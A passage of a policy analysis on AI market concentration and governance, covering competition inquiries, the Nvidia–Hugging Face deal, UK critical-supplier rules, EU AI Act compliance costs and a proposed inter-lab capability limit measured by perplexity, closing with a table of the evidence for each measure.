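A California law already requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Chae et al.). It covers companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so most open-weight models fall outside it.

### Keeping the market open

Vipra and Korinek propose that regulators keep the market contestable, so that new companies can still enter and challenge the leaders. Regulators would watch for predatory pricing, in which a leader sells at a loss to drive out rivals, and for providers that use their position to take over downstream markets. Because the market may still end up with only a few leading providers, regulators would also treat those providers somewhat like electricity companies, requiring them to meet standards for safety, privacy and reliability, charge reasonable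 prices, and give customers equal access.

The two parts of the proposal address different problems. A new competitor might have given Windsurf another supplier, while an equal-access rule might have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf off because of who was about to buy it. Such a rule could also make it harder for a provider to refuse a customer on safety grounds, unless the regulator wrote an exception. Brookings receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but a proposal to regulate leading providers as utilities does not appear to favour them.

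Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, argue that it is much easier to keep a market contestable than to make it contestable again. Many competition officials told them that agencies had missed or underestimated the forces that let Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft become dominant. Those companies remain dominant despite years of lawsuits and new regulation. This is some evidence that late action does little, but it doesn't prove that early action would have worked.

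The current inquiries mostly concern companies upstream of or adjacent to the model providers in the supply chain. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that the US Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, and that the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating the chip designer Arm. European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to rival chips and clouds. Ten civil society organisations fear that Nvidia could make Europe less dependent on particular models only by making it more dependent on Nvidia's chips.

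Hugging Face matters to downstream safety because developers use it to find model cards and trace which earlier models a model was built from. Its owner could require safety cards or remove dangerous derivatives, so Nvidia's plans for the platform matter for safety as well as for chip prices.

The EU may have trouble reviewing the deal. Its merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have EU turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is $150 million. Nvidia challenged the EU's review of its earlier purchase of the Israeli company Run:ai on these grounds. The European Court of Justice was due to rule on that case in December 2026.

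### Critical suppliers to British finance

A government can also accept that banks depend on a few suppliers and supervise those suppliers. In Britain, the Treasury may designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators published the rules for these companies in November 2024.

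Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, names no AI provider that the Treasury had designated by July 2026. Shelby reports only that commentators expected the designations to include major AI and cloud companies. The regime's effect on AI providers was therefore still hypothetical.

Banks themselves must already identify their important services, set a limit on how long each can be down, and show that they can stay within that limit during a severe disruption. Shelby mainly argues that a model can satisfy every rule about fairness and documentation and still be a dangerous dependency, because the bank has no tested replacement.

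A model that assesses loans may also keep running while its decisions slowly get worse, perhaps because the provider has updated it or the bank has gained a new kind of customer. A bank wouldn't detect this with a limit on downtime alone. Shelby proposes that banks also set a limit on how inaccurate the answers may become, rank their AI systems by how important and how replaceable they are, and prepare a fallback for each. The framework is sensible, but Shelby applies it only to illustrative examples and doesn't test whether banks that use it suffer less disruption.

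Designation would also do little against some threats. If another government ordered a provider to withdraw its models, as the United States did in June 2026, British regulators couldn't keep the service running, though they could have made sure beforehand that banks were prepared to lose it.

### Do duties on providers favour the largest?

Rules for providers can work against efforts to keep the market open, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A €5 million compliance team would cost 0.05% of revenue for a provider that earns €10 billion a year and 5% for one that earns €100 million.

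Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that a deeper problem than cost is that large technology companies have become "co-stewards" of the EU's AI rules. They help work out what a risk assessment involves, and they hold much of the computing power and expertise that the authorities need. The study, summarised in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, compares the AI Act with earlier EU ethics guidelines and the code of practice that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The companies that signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also sit on a task force that helps apply it.

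According to the Commission, independent experts wrote the code after consulting nearly 1,000 participants, including academics and civil society groups. The AI Office chairs the task force. The code is voluntary, so a provider can show another way that it complies. Regulators can't write useful tests for advanced models without learning from the people who build them.

The Act's design supports the Commission to some extent. Its heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, and almost no fine-tuners have duties under it. A small company building on another company's model gets information about that model and bears few of the provider's costs. The complaint is stronger for a mid-sized provider that crosses the threshold, since it faces the same duties as much richer rivals. It could follow a code those rivals helped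 to shape, or pay to develop its own evidence of compliance.

Oleart and Flores Moleón studied policy documents, which can show who has a say in the rules but not whether the rules drove any provider out of the market. If the rules did, the remaining providers might be easier to inspect, but customers would have fewer alternatives when one failed.

### Safety agreements between rivals

Providers could also agree on limits among themselves. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories set shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

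The limits need a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test, and p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't require anyone to agree on a list of dangerous tasks.

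Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model more capable without improving its text prediction. A laboratory might then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

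The agreement could be illegal even with a good measure. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they offer, and limiting capability limits the quality of the product. Safety isn't an automatic defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't let an industry decide for itself that competition is harmful.

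Unlike that ban, a capability limit would still let laboratories compete on price and on everything below the limit, and they could argue that the agreement prevents harm to people who aren't customers. But an agreement between the two market leaders would give a competition authority good reason to examine it closely. If a laboratory could decide whether a newcomer's safeguards were adequate, it could use the agreement to keep the newcomer out.

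Some forms of cooperation carry less risk. Anthropic's decision to publish its perplexity figures restricts nobody. The draft scale for rating jailbreaks that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google doesn't either, as long as each company remains free to decide how to respond. A government could also set the limit by law, as the SAFE AI Act would allow, and apply it to laboratories that would never have signed an agreement. A purely American agreement wouldn't bind Moonshot or other Chinese developers.

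A limit could either reduce or increase market concentration. It would constrain the leading developers first, giving slower rivals time to catch up. But those rivals would then have to pay for the same safeguards before they could exceed the limit.

### Which measures have evidence behind them

Most of these measures are too new for anyone to know whether they make products safer.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence of an effect on safety |
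|---|---|---|
| EU duties for providers | Enforceable since August | Formal requests and a reported inquiry, but no measured change in models |
| Safety cards | Proposal | None; the survey covers only what existing cards contain |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Announced in October and November | None yet |
| EU rules for high-risk products | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | None yet |
| Liability under the SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Economic theory only |
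| Competition inquiries | Under way | None for AI; experience with older technology markets suggests that late action does little |
| British regime for critical third parties | Rules published; no AI provider reported as designated by July | None for AI providers |
| Shared capability limits | Proposal | None |

The best evidence so far concerns direct orders to a provider. The June 2026 order showed how quickly a government can act through a single provider, but not that doing so prevented any harm.

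The EU's rules may eventually allow a better test. Researchers could compare models trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP to those trained with slightly less, since only the first group automatically faces the stricter duties. If the duties work, models above the threshold should resist misuse better than their training compute alone would predict. There may be too few models near the threshold for a firm answer, and some developers may deliberately stay just below it. Researchers would also need to test products built on both groups, since fine-tuning could undo any improvement.
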